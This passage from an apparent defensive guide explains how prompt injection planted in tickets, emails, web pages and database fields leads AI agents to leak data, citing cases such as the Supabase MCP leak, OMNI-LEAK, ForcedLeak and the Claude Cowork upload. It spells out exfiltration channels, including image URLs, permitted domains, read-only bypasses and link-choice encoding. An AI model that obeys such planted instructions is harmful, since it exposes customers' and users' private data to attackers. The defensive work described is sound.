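1. The attacker opens a support ticket and includes instructions for the assistant in the message.
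2. The ticket waits in the queue. Support staff can read it, but their accounts can't open the table of keys.
3. A developer asks the assistant to list the latest tickets, and the assistant reads the message.
4. Following the instructions, the assistant reads the keys and adds them to the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the keys.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, observed that most attacks of this kind depend on a user combining several MCP servers. In the Supabase case, a single server supplied the private data, the untrusted content and the outbound channel.

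The restrictions on customers and support staff worked throughout, but they didn't help because the planted text stayed in the database until someone with more access asked about it.

### What Supabase disputes

Supabase replied that September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The company accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can leak data, but it disputes parts of the story. It says that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and that it had no hosted MCP server at the time, only open-source software that others ran. It has since launched a hosted server.

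Supabase also objects that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, which the database still enforces. General Analysis had written that `service_role` bypasses it, and Supabase concedes that the server was running with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts agree on the facts. Row-level security wasn't flawed, but it gave no protection here because the assistant used a role exempt from its rules.

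Willison and Supabase also differ in emphasis on read-only mode. Willison noted that Supabase's documentation already recommended it and that it would have removed the outbound channel by preventing step 4, though he also saw enormous risk in a read-only connection. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode, because the agent can still read personal data and put it in its answer. The data then reaches an attacker only if there is a channel like those described earlier, such as an image address in the answer or another tool in the same editor. The shop's assistant can't use read-only mode anyway, because its job includes updating tickets.

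Supabase wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. The company's main advice is now never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live records a business runs on.

Safer settings help only if people use them. According to the documentation for Supabase's current server, the agent can access every project in the organisation if the server's address doesn't include a project setting. Supabase's dashboard fills in the project and read-only settings. But in an undated feature request to Supabase, a user complained that the official connector for Claude offered neither setting and granted write access to everything.

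### Giving the agent the requesting user's access

One fix is to run the agent's queries under a database role with the same rights as the person asking. With this fix, if a support worker had asked about the tickets in General Analysis's scenario, the agent could not have read the table of keys. Row-level security can restrict the role further, for example to one team's tickets. These rules apply regardless of who wrote the query. Oracle says its version, which covers rows and columns, applies equally to model-generated queries.

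This stops people from using the agent to see more than they could see themselves, but it doesn't protect data the requesting user is allowed to see. If every support worker in the shop may look up any customer, an agent with a support worker's access can still look up all 10,000.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of access control on a team of agents. An *orchestrator* agent takes the user's question and delegates parts of it to a database agent, which writes the queries, and a notification agent, which sends email. The database has a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. When an ordinary user asks a question, the database agent cannot read the private table or detect that it exists, so an attacker with an ordinary account cannot get the numbers by asking for them, however the request is worded.

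The attacker instead plants an instruction in a department name in the public table. Later, a privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted text, fetches the social security numbers with that user's access, and passes them to the orchestrator with a request to email them. The orchestrator has the notification agent send the email. The planted text influences all three agents, although only the database agent reads it in the table.

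The researchers wrote ten such attacks, each in one version that used the names of the private table and its columns and one that didn't. They also tested a team without the notification agent, where the planted text asked for the numbers to be copied into the public table. These are the results for a database with 20 rows per table, as the average number of user questions for each successful leak:

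| Model | By email, table names known | By email, names unknown | By copying, names known | By copying, names unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 34 | 8 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 20 | 3 | 41 |
| o4-mini | No leak | No leak | 59 | 500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak | 9 | 450 |

The copying attack is closer to the shop's situation, because the shop's assistant can't send mail but can write where outsiders can read. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked the numbers by email, but when the attacker knew the table names, it copied them into the public table in about one of every nine questions. The researchers suspect that training led it to treat unfamiliar email addresses as unsafe. A reviewer who tested only for attempts to send data out would have judged this model safe.

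Naik and colleagues conclude from the email results that hiding table names adds little protection. In the copying attack, however, hiding them made a large difference for most models, though a name can leak or an attacker can guess it.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the other agents, the agents leaked data by email on about one in 15 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the text that reached the orchestrator no longer looked suspicious.

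The paper estimates that even a success rate of 1 in 500 could cause a leak within five days at a company of 100 people, if each person has privileged access and asks one question a day, and every question retrieves the planted text. The models are from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The weakness in the access control doesn't depend on the rates, because permissions were based on the user even when a question, such as the one about Mark's department, didn't require the private table. Naik and colleagues recommend monitoring every exchange between agents, but they did not test limiting permissions to what each question requires.

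### Views that leave out columns

A *view* is a stored query that programs can use like a table. If the agent's role can read the view but not the table underneath, the agent cannot read columns the view omits. The shop's view could include a customer's name, delivery address and order status, and omit the phone number, refund history and staff's account notes. No planted instruction could then extract those notes through the database. The columns in the view would still be exposed for all 10,000 customers.

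Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes a kind of view that also restricts the rows. For the shop it might look like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW ticket_customer WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT name, delivery_address, order_status
FROM customers
WHERE customer_id = $@ticket_owner;
```

The application supplies the value of `ticket_owner` separately from the query. The model can write any query against this view and will get at most one customer's row. Without the `security_barrier` option, a function in the model's query might run on rows that the view's filter has not yet removed. The shop can serve 10,000 customers with one database role instead of 10,000.

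Ordinary Postgres, the open-source database that Supabase and many others use, can do something similar with row-level rules that check a customer number stored in the session's settings. This is risky if the model can write its own SQL, because a query can change that number.

### Fixed queries instead of free SQL

The shop can avoid that problem by not letting the model write SQL. A developer writes each query in advance and offers it as a tool, such as "find order", and the model supplies only the order number, as a parameter. The agent can then no longer open other tables, combine them in unexpected ways or call the database's built-in functions.

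A fixed query can still leak data if the model chooses the parameter. Suppose a tool looks up a customer by customer number. An attacker can plant an instruction for the assistant to call it with one number after another, and each call is a valid request.

### Why software must set the customer number

The shop could instruct the assistant to look up only the customer whose ticket is open, but that instruction would just be more text in the model's context, and a prompt injection could override it. The security company Tenable tested a similar instruction on a demonstration travel agent it built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. According to SecurityBrief, the agent had explicit orders to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* reports that a simple prompt injection still made the agent disclose several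 customers' records, including credit card details.

The alternative is to take the choice away from the model. Google's *AuthServices* describes a feature of its database toolbox that fills in a tool's parameter from the user's sign-in token, a digitally signed proof of identity, replacing any value the model supplies. Another page of the toolbox's documentation, *alloydb-ai-nl*, recommends this kind of parameter because the model can't see it.

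That feature suits a chatbot that customers use directly. In the shop, the person signed in is an employee, so the token would identify the wrong person. The software has to take the number from the ticket:

1. An employee opens ticket 812 and asks for a reply.
2. The software reads the ticket's owner from the database and finds customer 4417, who was logged in when they opened it.
3. The software starts a new context that contains only this ticket and the employee's request.
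4. The model calls "look up customer", a tool that now takes no arguments. The software fills in 4417.
5. The model calls "update ticket" with the text of the reply. The software adds it to ticket 812.

If the ticket contains an instruction to fetch customer 5000's address, the model can't follow it because the tool doesn't accept a customer number. An attacker who repeatedly gets past the model's defences will still see only their own details.

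The third step matters as much as the fourth. If an employee asks the assistant to answer all of today's tickets in one session, each customer's record stays in the context while the assistant writes to later tickets. The stranger who sent the fortieth ticket could then use it to collect data from the other 39.

| What determines the assistant's access | Customers a planted instruction can reach |
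|---|---|
| A general role for the whole database | 10,000 |
| The employee's rights, if staff may look up anyone | 10,000 |
| Each ticket's owner, with all forty tickets in one session | Up to 39 |
| Each ticket's owner, with a new session for each ticket | 1, the owner |
| A ticket from someone who has not logged in | 0 |

The first figure measures what an attack can reach, but a single leak may expose less. In *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, Sharbat (2025) describes how the security company Zenity attacked a replica of a customer service agent that McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent had a general connection to a database of customer accounts in Salesforce. One email from a stranger made it reply with dozens of account records, and Sharbat estimates that it could leak about 100 rows of a file at a time. The shop could cap the number of records per session, which would slow a thief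 down but not stop one who keeps sending emails.

The arrangement works only if the software identifies the owner by their login and not by the sender's address on an email, which anyone can forge. The assistant must also be unable to change a ticket's owner, because otherwise it could choose the customer number indirectly. Even then, the assistant can tell the customer something false or repeat a staff note they were never meant to see. Leaving the notes out of the view prevents the assistant from repeating them.

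### Read-only modes that could write

Many MCP servers for databases offer a read-only mode, and some enforce it by inspecting the model's queries before passing them on. This has often failed. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, one server checked whether a query began with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data. A single string can hold several statements, so a query could begin with a read and continue with a change. Datadog Security Labs found a related flaw in another server, which ran each query inside a read-only transaction. The server also accepted several statements at once, so a query could end the transaction and then make changes.

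Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL* reports that in July 2026 the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 such servers, most of which followed three patterns.

In September 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, disclosed two flaws in its own Postgres server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) explains that the server relied on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so crafted SQL in content that the agent processed could change data. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a worse flaw. Even in the default read-only mode, planted text could run operating system commands on the database's host machine if the company using the agent ran its own Postgres server and had given the agent's role excessive rights. An agent whose only tool was a read-only query could therefore run code. Version 1.1.7 of AWS's server fixes both flaws.

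AWS says the strongest control is a database role with only the privileges the agent needs, because the database then enforces the limit on any SQL it receives. AWS also warns against connecting as a superuser, which ignores row-level security and can read stored credentials. Supabase's read-only mode runs queries as a read-only database user. A role that can't change data may still have privileges it doesn't need. Forkast advises removing the right to read files on the server, after a flaw in another product, Postgres MCP Pro, let queries read them.

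The shop's assistant needs to write to the database, so it should have two roles. The lookup tool uses a role that can only read the customer view. The update tool uses a role that can add a reply to a ticket but can't access the customer table or set a refund to "approved". These roles would have prevented the €240 refund, but they would not stop the assistant from writing a false reply or including private data already in its context.

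### Copies without real customers

A development database filled with fake or anonymized records removes most of the risk to customers, as long as it contains no working keys. In General Analysis's scenario, a developer using one would have leaked only dummy keys. Supabase admits that many people who build apps with AI tools have no development database and work directly on the live one.

Disguising real data means replacing the names and phone numbers that customers typed into complaints, as well as those in their own columns. The shop's developers can use the disguised copy to test the assistant, including with planted instructions, but its support staff need the real data to answer customers' questions about their parcels.

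### Narrowing a mailbox

Software can limit which messages in a mailbox the assistant sees. The narrowest useful limit is the *thread*, the chain of messages that belongs to one ticket. If the software supplies the thread and the assistant has no search tool, the assistant never sees a malicious email elsewhere in the mailbox and can't fetch other customers' emails. It still sees any malicious instructions inside the thread and any private information quoted in earlier replies.

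Limits by folder or date are looser. An agent limited to the support folder can't read staff contracts or supplier negotiations, but it can still read every customer's emails there. A 30-day limit reduces how much old mail an attacker can reach and eventually excludes planted messages, but it doesn't block one that arrived this morning. If the mail provider grants access only to whole mailboxes, the shop's own software must apply these limits before the text reaches the model.

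The software opens the mailbox with an access token, which stands in for the password. A token that expires after an hour is of little use to a thief the next day. For agents on its own platform, Google Cloud also ties each token to the agent's certificate, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. Neither measure stops an injected instruction, because the agent acts on it while its own token is valid. Both limit the damage if an agent leaks a token, as the agent in the Supabase scenario leaked keys to other services.

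The company can also keep mail from outsiders and confidential mail in separate sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's advice that a model processing email from external individuals should not have access to privileged tools. A tool that searches internal mail counts as privileged, even though it only reads. EchoLeak worked because Copilot could put a stranger's email and the company's private files in the same context. An employee may forward a stranger's email to a colleague, so sorting by sender isn't enough. The software needs to treat the whole thread as outside mail if any message in it came from outside.

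Operators can also restrict which messages start the agent. Zenity's replica ran whenever any email arrived, with no employee involved. Sharbat recommends listing the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. A support desk can't do this because it has to accept email from strangers, but it can have the assistant run only when an employee opens a ticket. This at least stops an attacker from making a thousand attempts overnight by sending a thousand emails.

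### Drafting without sending

An email agent can be useful without being able to send mail. Considus, which makes a connector for Proton Mail, describes the connector's three settings in *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026). The read-only setting has no tools that change mail or files. The "organise" setting lets the assistant file, label and draft messages but omits the five tools that send mail. The full setting has every tool. Considus prefers removing a tool to having the server refuse its use, because a refusal appears in the conversation and an attacker can use planted instructions to argue against it.

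If a user allows sending, the connector records where it first saw each address. The assistant can write to addresses that have appeared in the sender or recipient fields of a message, but not to those found only in the body or an attachment. This blocks a planted request to forward invoices to a new address. It seems less useful against a stranger who writes from the address where they want to receive the data, because that address is in the sender field.

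The shop's equivalent is to let the assistant draft ticket replies for an employee to post. The screen that displays the drafts must not load outside images.

### What narrow access costs

An assistant is often worth having because it can search everything. An employee may want to know what customers have said about the new courier, whether two people received each other's parcels, or whether one person is claiming refunds under several names. An assistant that can see only one customer at a time can't answer any of these questions. Fixed queries are similarly limiting because a developer has to anticipate each question, whereas a model that writes its own SQL can answer questions nobody anticipated.

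Simple additions can restore some of this usefulness. A database view that counts complaints by courier and week, without names, lets the agent answer part of the courier question while exposing little data. When two parcels have been swapped, the employee can click to add the second customer to the session. The software should accept that click only from the employee and then keep the reply as a draft, because the context now holds a second person's data.

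For open-ended searches, the shop can run the assistant in a separate mode that reads all the tickets but has no update tool and shows its answers only on the employee's screen. A planted ticket can still distort an answer, or leak it if the screen loads outside images. Such a leak could expose far more data than one from a session limited to one customer. The employee may also paste part of an answer into a reply, which bypasses the restriction that keeps answers on the screen.

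The shop therefore has to work out how many of its requests need the wide search. If most of them concern one customer's order, it can make the narrow mode the default and reserve the search for a few trained staff. If the search is the main reason for buying the assistant, permissions will do much less to protect the 10,000 records. According to the NCSC's guidance, a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

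## Closing the ways out: links, images and network requests

Narrow permissions limit how much data an agent can collect when it follows a planted instruction, and controls on outgoing requests limit how much of that data reaches the attacker. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues that the main defence belongs at the outgoing request. A planted instruction can be worded in any number of ways, but an application contacts outside servers in only a few ways, which its developers can list and restrict.

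*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that summarised web pages. Hidden instructions in the pages told it to send a secret from its context to an outside server, and it did so in about 89% of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, a check of the agent's final answer found nothing wrong. Defences in the prompt helped little, while network controls worked considerably better. The agent ran on a small model with minimal safeguards, so the 89% doesn't apply to current products. Checking the final answer would probably miss attacks on those products too, because a request made halfway through a task may leave no trace in the answer.

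The researchers also had the agent split the secret across several requests, which got past simple filters that scan outgoing data for private information. The four controls below restrict what the screen loads, where requests can go, who writes the address, or whether a live request happens, and none of them depends on recognising private data.

### Blocking images and links on the screen

A browser requests an image only if the page it is displaying contains one. The shop can therefore close this channel by showing the assistant's answers as plain text:

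1. The software waits for the complete answer and turns every image and link in it into ordinary text.
2. It sends the cleaned answer to the employee's browser.
3. The page's content security policy tells the browser to refuse images from any server that is not on a short list, in case step 1 missed one.

The order matters because in SearchLeak the browser requested the image before Copilot's software had cleaned the answer, and the flaw exposed emails and two-factor login codes (Okemwa, 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*). The third step is also incomplete, because an image policy doesn't stop an employee from clicking a link.

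Blocking malicious images in an application's own display doesn't stop them from loading on another screen that shows the same answer. PromptArmor found this problem on OpenAI's developer platform. When someone opened the record of an answer, the platform's log viewer loaded the malicious image even if the application had blocked it. The person most likely to open that record is a reviewer investigating a suspicious answer.

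Employees lose product photos and clickable links. The shop's software, rather than the model, can use the order number in the database to add a link to the order page.

### Three allow lists that let data out

An allow list permits requests to certain domains and blocks all others. A content security policy is an allow list that the browser enforces. A firewall can enforce an allow list for the server the agent runs on. In each of the following attacks, the allow list worked as configured, and the data left through a permitted domain.

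In ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce Agentforce, the instructions that arrived through the public web form told the agent to end its answer with an image and to put the email addresses of sales leads in the image's URL. Salesforce's policy blocked images from unknown servers, but its list of allowed domains still included one whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered that domain, and the leads' data appeared in their server's log, as Willison (2025) explains. Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted URLs, according to The Hacker News (2025). That fix depends on another list that someone must keep current.

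The Google Forms attack on Superhuman (January 2026) used `docs.google.com`, which was a permitted domain. A form's creator can make a link that already contains the answers, and opening the link submits them, even when the browser loads it as an image. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that one AI response leaked parts of more than 40 emails, although the user had only asked for a summary of recent mail and never opened the planted message.

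Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the first working day after the report. Removing Google from the list would not have been enough, because the assistant's web search could open any address and so send data straight to an attacker's server.

*Claude Cowork, January 2026.* Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach very few domains. One of them is Anthropic's API, which accepts file uploads. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a document whose hidden instructions included the attacker's API key. Cowork used the key to upload the victim's file to the attacker's Anthropic account. The domain restriction allowed the upload because it didn't check whose account received the data.

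PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, a small model. A different test showed that the stronger Opus 4.5 could leak files in the same way. Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw before Cowork existed. After PromptArmor published, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

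### When a permitted site is unsafe

These cases suggest that allowing only reputable sites is not enough, because a permitted site is unsafe if an outsider can receive data through it. Google and Anthropic are reputable, but anyone can get an account with either. Willison noted in November 2025 that the default list of allowed sites for the browser in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, even included `webhook.site`, a service for recording incoming requests for whoever set up the page.

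An attacker can also receive data through a site that forwards requests, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak. Many ordinary websites have *redirects*, addresses that send the visitor to another site, so software that checks only the first domain may approve a request that ends at the attacker's server. The software has to check every address in the chain.

A list of permitted sites can let through sites the developer didn't intend. In Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages, permitting `example.com` also permits every subdomain, such as `docs.example.com`. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* also warns of lookalike names, which replace a Latin letter with a similar Cyrillic one. A developer who copies such a name into the list permits a different site.

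Finally, a list restricts only the requests that are checked against it. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that web search and web fetching in Cowork bypass the network restrictions entirely. Anthropic documents this, but an administrator who had locked down the virtual machine could easily miss it.

### Fetching only addresses the model did not compose

Most of these leaks required the model to write an address with private data in it. Anthropic's fetching tool, `web_fetch`, blocks this step. It checks each address the model requests against those already in the conversation and refuses any that the model made up. An injected instruction to append a customer's phone number to an address therefore fails, even if the model follows it.

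The protection depends on which parts of the conversation an allowed address can come from. Anthropic's documentation lists user messages, results from the developer's own tools, and earlier search or fetch results. Willison pointed out in 2025 that many applications paste untrusted text into the user message. In the shop, the ticket search is one of the developer's own tools, so a link in a stranger's ticket would be allowed. Anthropic now offers a setting that excludes addresses found only in results from the developer's tools.

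Opening a link can leak information about customers even if the attacker wrote the address in advance and it contains no customer data. A planted ticket could tell the assistant to open a link only if a certain person is a customer, and the attacker would learn the answer from the server's log. If the ticket listed several links, each for a different answer, the assistant's choice would reveal more.

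Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter attack on Claude used a series of such choices. His site presented the links as a way for AI assistants to identify their users. It showed the links only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude, so a person checking the site would have seen nothing odd. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic had closed the loophole by July 2026.

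### How much a choice of links can carry

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the model chooses among *k* links, one fetch can carry at most

log₂ *k* bits

If each page has 27 links, one for each letter and one for a space, each fetch can carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Sending a 12-letter name takes 12 fetches, which together can carry about 57 bits. With a link for every pair of characters, each page would need 27² = 729 links, but the name would take only six fetches.

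After *n* fetches, the attacker can distinguish *kⁿ* messages. Anthropic's tool doesn't limit the number of fetches by default, but a developer can set a limit. A limit of five would cut a 12-letter name short, but five choices among 27 links can still distinguish about 14 million messages. Three fetches are enough to identify one of the shop's 10,000 customers by number, since 27³ is 19,683. A limit therefore helps much more against the theft of whole documents than against the theft of a single fact.

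### Checking addresses against a public index

OpenAI faced the same trick. After ShadowLeak, it restricted the addresses ChatGPT could open, but Radware's next attack, ZombieAgent, supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI then restricted links from emails, for instance to those in a well-known public index.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published on 28 January, explains the general approach. A trusted-site list was not enough, partly because of redirects and partly because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead checks the exact address:

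1. A crawler records public web addresses without access to any user's conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for it in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent may load it.
4. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

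An address built from a user's private data is unlikely to be in the index already, so the check stops the usual leak even on a domain the attacker owns. OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak user data through the address itself. The page may still contain false information or planted instructions, and a user who accepts the warning can still send the data.

Rehberger, who reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023, considers the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he notes that an attacker can still assign a meaning to each of several indexed pages. Thirty-six pages are enough for the letters and digits, and the owner of a larger website probably has that many in the index already. OpenAI also acknowledges this trick in its technical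 paper.

He suggests storing each response for a few minutes, or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. If each letter has one page, the name "Anna" would then reach the attacker only as an *a* and an *n*. This makes the attack harder but doesn't end it, because an attacker could prepare a separate page for each letter in each position, so that no name would need the same page twice. A 12-letter name would require 12 × 27 = 324 indexed pages.

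Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's own developers may not use the check. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, from April 2026, describes a flaw that fits this concern. A planted email could make OpenAI's Codex agent leak other emails through an image address pointing to a Google Form, as in the Superhuman attack. PromptArmor says OpenAI has fixed the flaw. An image address containing someone's private emails would not have been in a public index, so the check either did not cover images in Codex or failed there.

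### Cached pages and Lockdown Mode

Fetching a page sends a live request that the site's owner can see, even if the address is indexed. The provider can prevent this by copying web pages in advance and serving the agent only these cached copies. No request then reaches the attacker's server while the agent works, so the attacker can't learn which link the agent chose, however many there are.

This holds only if the software never live-fetches a page that is missing from its cache. Anthropic's fetching tool also caches pages, but mainly for speed, and the attacker still sees the first request for any page not yet in the cache. A reviewer should ask what happens when a page is not cached.

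OpenAI uses cached browsing in Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for business customers on 13 February 2026 and began rolling out to personal accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as deterministic, meaning that ordinary software switches features off regardless of what the model decides. The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the restrictions:

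| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only | Current information, and any page missing from the cache |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show them or fetch them from the web | Pictures that help explain an answer, though image generation still works |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off | Long research reports and tasks carried out on websites |
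| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access | Programs that need live data |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off | Convenience, since the user must upload files by hand |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections | Some services, including personal finance and shopping agents |

Lockdown Mode still leaves several ways for data to get out. In company workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators must decide which apps and actions to allow. It doesn't affect network access in Codex or stop users from sharing conversations. On personal accounts, and on business accounts that customers set up themselves, users can also turn it off for a single chat.

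Planted instructions can still reach the model in a cached page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. OpenAI does not guarantee that data won't leak, and says that enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques remain risks.

In its advice to administrators, OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, because the app can supply sensitive data but reading doesn't change anything an outsider might see. OpenAI recommends against write actions, even in trusted apps, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. The shop's administrator can't confirm this for the ticket tool.

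### Settings for the shop's assistant

The shop's assistant has no need to browse the web, so its settings can be stricter than ChatGPT's:

1. The staff screen shows answers as plain text. Its content security policy permits images only from the shop's own server, which must not forward requests or fetch outside addresses.
2. The same rule applies wherever the assistant's text appears later, including the customer's ticket page, staff notifications, mobile apps and logs. Link previews are off in any chat application that staff use with the assistant.
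3. The assistant has no tool that opens web addresses. If it needs to know where a parcel is, the shop's software asks the courier, using the tracking number in the order record. The model supplies neither the address nor the number.
4. A firewall lets the assistant's server contact only the mailbox, the database, the courier and the model's provider. The shop's software holds the access key for the provider, and the model cannot replace it with another. This prevents the substitution that worked in Cowork.
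5. Someone owns the list of permitted domains, renews the shop's registrations and removes entries that nobody uses. After each software update, that person repeats the harmless test with an outside image and link.

If the shop later needs web research, it should run that in a separate session without customer data. Cached pages are the safest option for this research. If the shop uses a live fetching tool instead, it should allow only a few domains, exclude links found in tickets and emails, and limit the number of fetches.

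These settings would stop the assistant from leaking data through an image or a web request, and a support desk would lose little by using them. The assistant could still copy another customer's address into the stranger's ticket, because that leak passes through the shop's own website. The settings also don't prevent a false summary or a wrongly approved refund.

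## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The leak through the shop's own website is possible because the same model reads a stranger's ticket and calls the update tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend designs that break this connection, on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions".

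The principle rests on the same worst-case assumption about the model as the map of the shop's exposure. In his commentary on Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison assumes that anyone who gets text into the model's context controls all its later output, so the designer has to limit what that output can do.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a version of this principle, with the proof checked by computer. It compares two agents that have the same plan and permissions, one whose model may obey planted instructions and one whose model never does. The first agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can't use planted instructions to learn anything about the user's private data that they couldn't also learn by writing to the second. For example, an assistant whose job is to send its user's free hours to anyone requesting a meeting can reveal those hours in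 response to planted instructions and still pass this test, because a genuine request would reveal them too.

When an agent first reads untrusted content, software can guarantee relative security by permanently withdrawing every tool that a planted instruction could make the agent call. Dongol's result holds no matter how readily the model obeys. It assumes that the agent settles its plan before reading, that each planted instruction causes only one tool call, that the private data doesn't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. If the agent reads a stranger's email and then a private record, it can leak the record before the software withdraws its sending tool. The guarantee also fails if the software returns the tool while the email is still in the context. The theorem covers leaks but not false summaries or altered records.

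In the shop, this rule would remove the update tool as soon as the assistant opened a ticket, so the assistant could never post a reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that leave an agent more useful than this rule does.

### Choosing the actions before reading anything

In the *action-selector* pattern, the model reads the user's request and picks from a list of predefined actions. A shop's chatbot might offer a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. Some actions have blanks for the model to fill in, such as the order number in a prepared query. The results go straight to the user and never to the model, so text planted in an order cannot influence it. An attack pasted into the request can still influence the model, but can only trigger an action on the list. The pattern cannot handle tasks in which the model has to read something first,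 such as writing a summary, or requests that the developers did not foresee.

The *plan-then-execute* pattern allows more. The model writes a complete list of tool calls before any tool returns data, and software then makes those calls in order. The results can supply content for later calls but cannot add a call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that a user asks to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two steps:

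1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to John Doe's address, with the body still blank.

Suppose an outsider has sent the user a calendar invitation with an instruction hidden in its description. The model sees the instruction only after step 1, when it writes the body of the email. The instruction can't make the software send the outsider a copy, because the plan contains only one email and its address is already set. But it can put false content in the body, such as the wrong time for a meeting or a request that the boss approve a payment. The email comes from the user's own account, so the boss has good reason to believe it.

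The recipient is safe here only because the user named him. If the user asks the assistant to tell their "regular collaborators" about a vacation, it has to find those people in old mail and meetings, and planted text might cause it to add an outsider to the list. A plan also protects less when its tools are broad. Even if a plan only lets the assistant find and move files, a planted instruction could change which files it finds and make it move them to a public network drive.

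*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the component that carries out the plan only the tool that the current step needs. If the first step adds up costs and the second emails the total, the email tool should be unavailable during the first step. This is especially important when another agent carries out each step, because that agent may choose its own tool calls after reading untrusted results.

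In the *code-then-execute* pattern, the model writes a program instead of a list:

```python
schedule = read_calendar(today)
text = quarantined_model("Format this schedule", schedule)
send_email(to=john_doe, body=text)
```

The model in the second line has no tools, but it still writes the body, so planted text can falsify the email just as before. A program has the advantage of loops and conditions. For example, it can email each person whose meeting has moved without the planner knowing in advance how many there are. Planted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new one. Neither pattern can handle a task whose next step depends on instructions the agent finds while carrying it out.

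### What an SQL agent loses

An SQL agent answers ordinary-language questions by writing database queries, and sometimes Python code to analyse or chart the results. In the usual design, the model reads each result, checks whether it answers the question, and revises the query if it doesn't. A malicious record in the results can therefore influence the next query or piece of code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues remove this risk by having code process the results without any model reading them.

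The agent can still write a query and draw a chart, but it can no longer judge whether the data answers the question. Suppose an employee of the shop asks how many parcels arrived late last month. The model writes a query that counts orders marked "late", but the database uses the word "delayed", so the count is zero. A model that saw the zero might have checked which words the column contains. With this design, the employee gets the zero and may conclude that no parcels arrived late.

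The shop could recover some of the lost ability by giving the model a list of the permitted values in each column. The software could also report how many rows a query returned, since a row count can't contain an instruction. Neither measure helps when the answer depends on customers' own words, as when an employee asks why people keep returning a certain jacket. The pattern also doesn't limit which data a query can read, so the agent still needs a database role with narrow permissions.

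### Reading each item in isolation

In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate model reads each item and returns a small result, and a second stage combines the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. One model per file checks whether the file is an invoice, and another model then writes the email and attaches the matching files. A malicious file may end up attached, but its author could also have done that by making it look like an invoice. The file can't change the results for other files or make the agent fetch anything else.

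The second stage needs protection too. If ordinary code combines the results, it should limit the weight of any single item. If a model combines them, software must first check that each result is harmless, for example that it is a number.

Isolation rules out tasks that require reading several items together. The shop's assistant could still count complaints about the courier, but it would not notice that two customers had received each other's parcels unless the developers had thought to extract the order number from each complaint and compare them.

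### A planner that never sees the text

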